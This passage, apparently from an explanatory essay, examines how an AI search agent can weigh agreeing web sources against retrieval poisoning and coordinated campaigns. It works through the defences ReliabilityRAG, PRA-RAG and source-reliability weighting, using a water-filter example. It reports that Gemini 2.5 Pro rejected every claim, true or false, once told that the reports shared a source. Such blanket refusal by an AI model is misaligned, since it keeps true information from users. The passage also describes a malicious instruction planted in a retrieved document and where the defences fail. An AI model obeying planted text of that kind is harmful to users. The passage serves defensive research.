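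*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for web search. The method gets an answer from each page and uses a second model to check which answers contradict one another. It then keeps the largest set of pages with no contradictions, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked pages, and writes the final answer from that set.

In one test, the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the lowest-ranked of ten documents. Without a defence, Llama 3.2's accuracy on questions about current events fell from 64% to 13%. With the method, it fell from 70% to 68%.

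Shen and colleagues prove that if attackers control at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker rarely errs, the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the method works against any minority of malicious documents. They assume that attackers can't easily place many pages high in the search results. Two decades of work against search manipulation make this assumption plausible for some queries, but it is less plausible for an obscure product, because a cheap press release can appear on hundreds of sites.

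The method would do nothing in the water-filter example. All fourteen pages agree, so the largest set without contradictions contains all of them. If the agent also found three genuine laboratory reports that the filter fails, the method would discard the reports because the fourteen pages form the larger set. Removing copies first would leave four pages against three reports, and the method would still give the wrong answer.

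*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry instead of contradictions to choose texts. It represents every combination of a few retrieved texts as a point, with similar meanings close together. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these points and contains more than half of them, and builds the answer from the combination at the centre. In one test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and 71% of answers were correct.

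The guarantee requires that more than half of the combinations contain only genuine texts. If the program retrieves ten texts and combines them in pairs, there are 45 pairs. With two false texts, 28 pairs are entirely genuine, but with three, only 21 are, so the guarantee no longer applies. Even when it applies, the guarantee only limits how far false texts can move the combined meaning, and doesn't prove that the answer is true. Tan and colleagues also assume that false texts lie apart from genuine ones to show that the chosen centre lies among the genuine texts.

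These methods weight pages equally or almost equally. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that weights pages by how reliable their sources have been. Like the truth-discovery algorithms, it estimates reliability from how often each source agrees with the weighted vote, using a set of factual questions. In one case, two sources dated a television season to November 2018 and one to November 2017. The system correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated that source to be 89% reliable and the other two 26% and 32%.

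The system's estimates for two politicians and an account on X were within eight percentage points of what fact-checkers' verdicts implied. But Hwang and colleagues warn that it works less well on specialised subjects, where there is little to check a source against, and that it would keep trusting a reliable account after someone hacked the account. Colluders could also defeat it, as they could earlier truth-discovery methods, by telling the truth about everything except the claim they wanted to plant.

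### Which check would help most

In the water-filter example, the agent has reached a probability of 15% and must decide what to look up next. The table shows how different findings would change that probability.

| What the agent finds | Probability that the filter works |
|---|---|
| Ten more pages that repeat the press release | 15% |
| One party wrote all four origins | 5% |
| No such party exists | 37% |
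| Another unconnected person's test, right 65% of the time | 24% if it agrees, 8% if not |
| A laboratory test, right 95% of the time | 76% if it agrees, 1% if not |

The laboratory test helps most because it is the only finding that could make the claim more likely than not, but it would go against the filter about 82% of the time. The test must also be outside the maker's control, since a laboratory that the maker paid and could silence would be a fifth origin under the same suspicion.

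The next most useful step is to investigate a possible campaign. The chance of one was 5% before the agent read anything, but four matching origins for an unlikely claim raise it to 70%. Clearing the two home testers would help a good deal. The probability would be 32% if there were still a 5% chance that the maker wrote the forum thread as well as the press release.

### Motive, cost, dissent and stakes

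The 5% chance of a campaign was an assumption, and it should depend on who benefits from the claim and how easily they could fake the evidence. If the chance is 0.1%, the four origins make the claim 36% likely. At 1% the claim is 27% likely, and at 20% it is 7% likely.

The filter's maker benefits and would have issued its press release whether or not the filter worked, so the agent should not count the release. Leaving it out lowers the figure based on origins alone from 37% to 24%. Once the agent allows for a 5% chance of a campaign, the figure is 15% with or without the release, because the fourth matching origin adds support but also makes a campaign more likely, and the two effects cancel out.

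The agent should again count origins when it estimates the cost of faking the evidence. The other ten pages are copies that websites and bloggers made unprompted, so they cost the maker nothing. A campaign would need only a press release, a forum thread and two invented testers. A small company could easily afford this at the prices CCTV reported for placing articles. An entry in a certification body's own register would be much harder to fake.

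The agent should also look wherever an unhappy customer would have complained. If the forum's moderators delete criticism, or the filter went on sale last week, the lack of complaints means little. Finding a complaint wouldn't necessarily weaken the case. If one of the four origins had denied the claim, that would have ruled out a single party behind all four, and the probability would still be 15%.

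How high the probability must be depends on how bad each possible mistake is. If a family trusting a useless filter and drinking lead is ten times worse than missing out on a good filter, the agent should recommend the filter only when it is more than 91% likely to work. But suppose the same fourteen pages had warned that the filter adds lead to the water. The warning would be only 15% likely to be true, but the agent should still pass it on if ignoring a true warning is at least six times as bad as heeding a false one.

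### Honest witnesses without standing

A rule that discounts unknown people who agree with each other will sometimes discount people who are telling the truth. Factory workers or patients with a complaint may have no track record as sources and may only be able to post on a forum from new accounts. They may use the same words because a campaigner gave them a template. An agent that treats them as one origin, or as a probable campaign, will give most weight to institutions, which may include the ones they are complaining about.

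In the water filter example, suppose that five customers in the forum thread had each tested their own filter. There would then be eight origins, and counting them as independent gives the claim a probability of 88%. With a 5% chance of a single hidden author, the probability is only 7%, less than the 15% for four origins, so the customers' reports of their own tests would make the claim less believable.

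The agent should discount witnesses when it finds evidence that they are connected, not because they are obscure. Tracing copies carefully does little harm to honest witnesses. On the real articles in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the filter wrongly merged only 12 of 1,038 independent chains. Careless merging does more harm. In the simulation, raising the rate of wrong mergers from 5% to 30% reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted from 49% to 42%, without keeping out any more copied or reworded lies.

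General suspicion is much more damaging. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read a note that several reports came from one source, it rejected every claim, true or false. The agent should therefore estimate the risk of a campaign for each claim. If the eight people had nothing to gain and the risk was 0.1%, their agreement would make the claim 57% likely instead of 7%. The agent should also ask whether honest witnesses would be likely to disagree. Home tests for lead often give different results, so unanimous results are suspicious. If the customers had instead reported that the filter's casing split open, which nobody could miss, eight matching reports would be somewhat stronger evidence than four, even with a 5% risk of a campaign.

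An agent can also decline to believe a claim without denying it. It could tell the user that several customers report good results, that it found no laboratory test, and that it doesn't know whether the customers are connected. This reports the customers' experience and gives someone a reason to check it.

None of this fully answers the objection, because some witnesses can't safely show that they are separate people. Workers who would lose their jobs if their employer identified them have good reason to hide the details that would set them apart. Bara suggests that cryptography might let a journalist prove that two reports came from different sources without naming either. But such a proof depends on people declaring their sources truthfully, and how to give them a reason to do so is an open problem.
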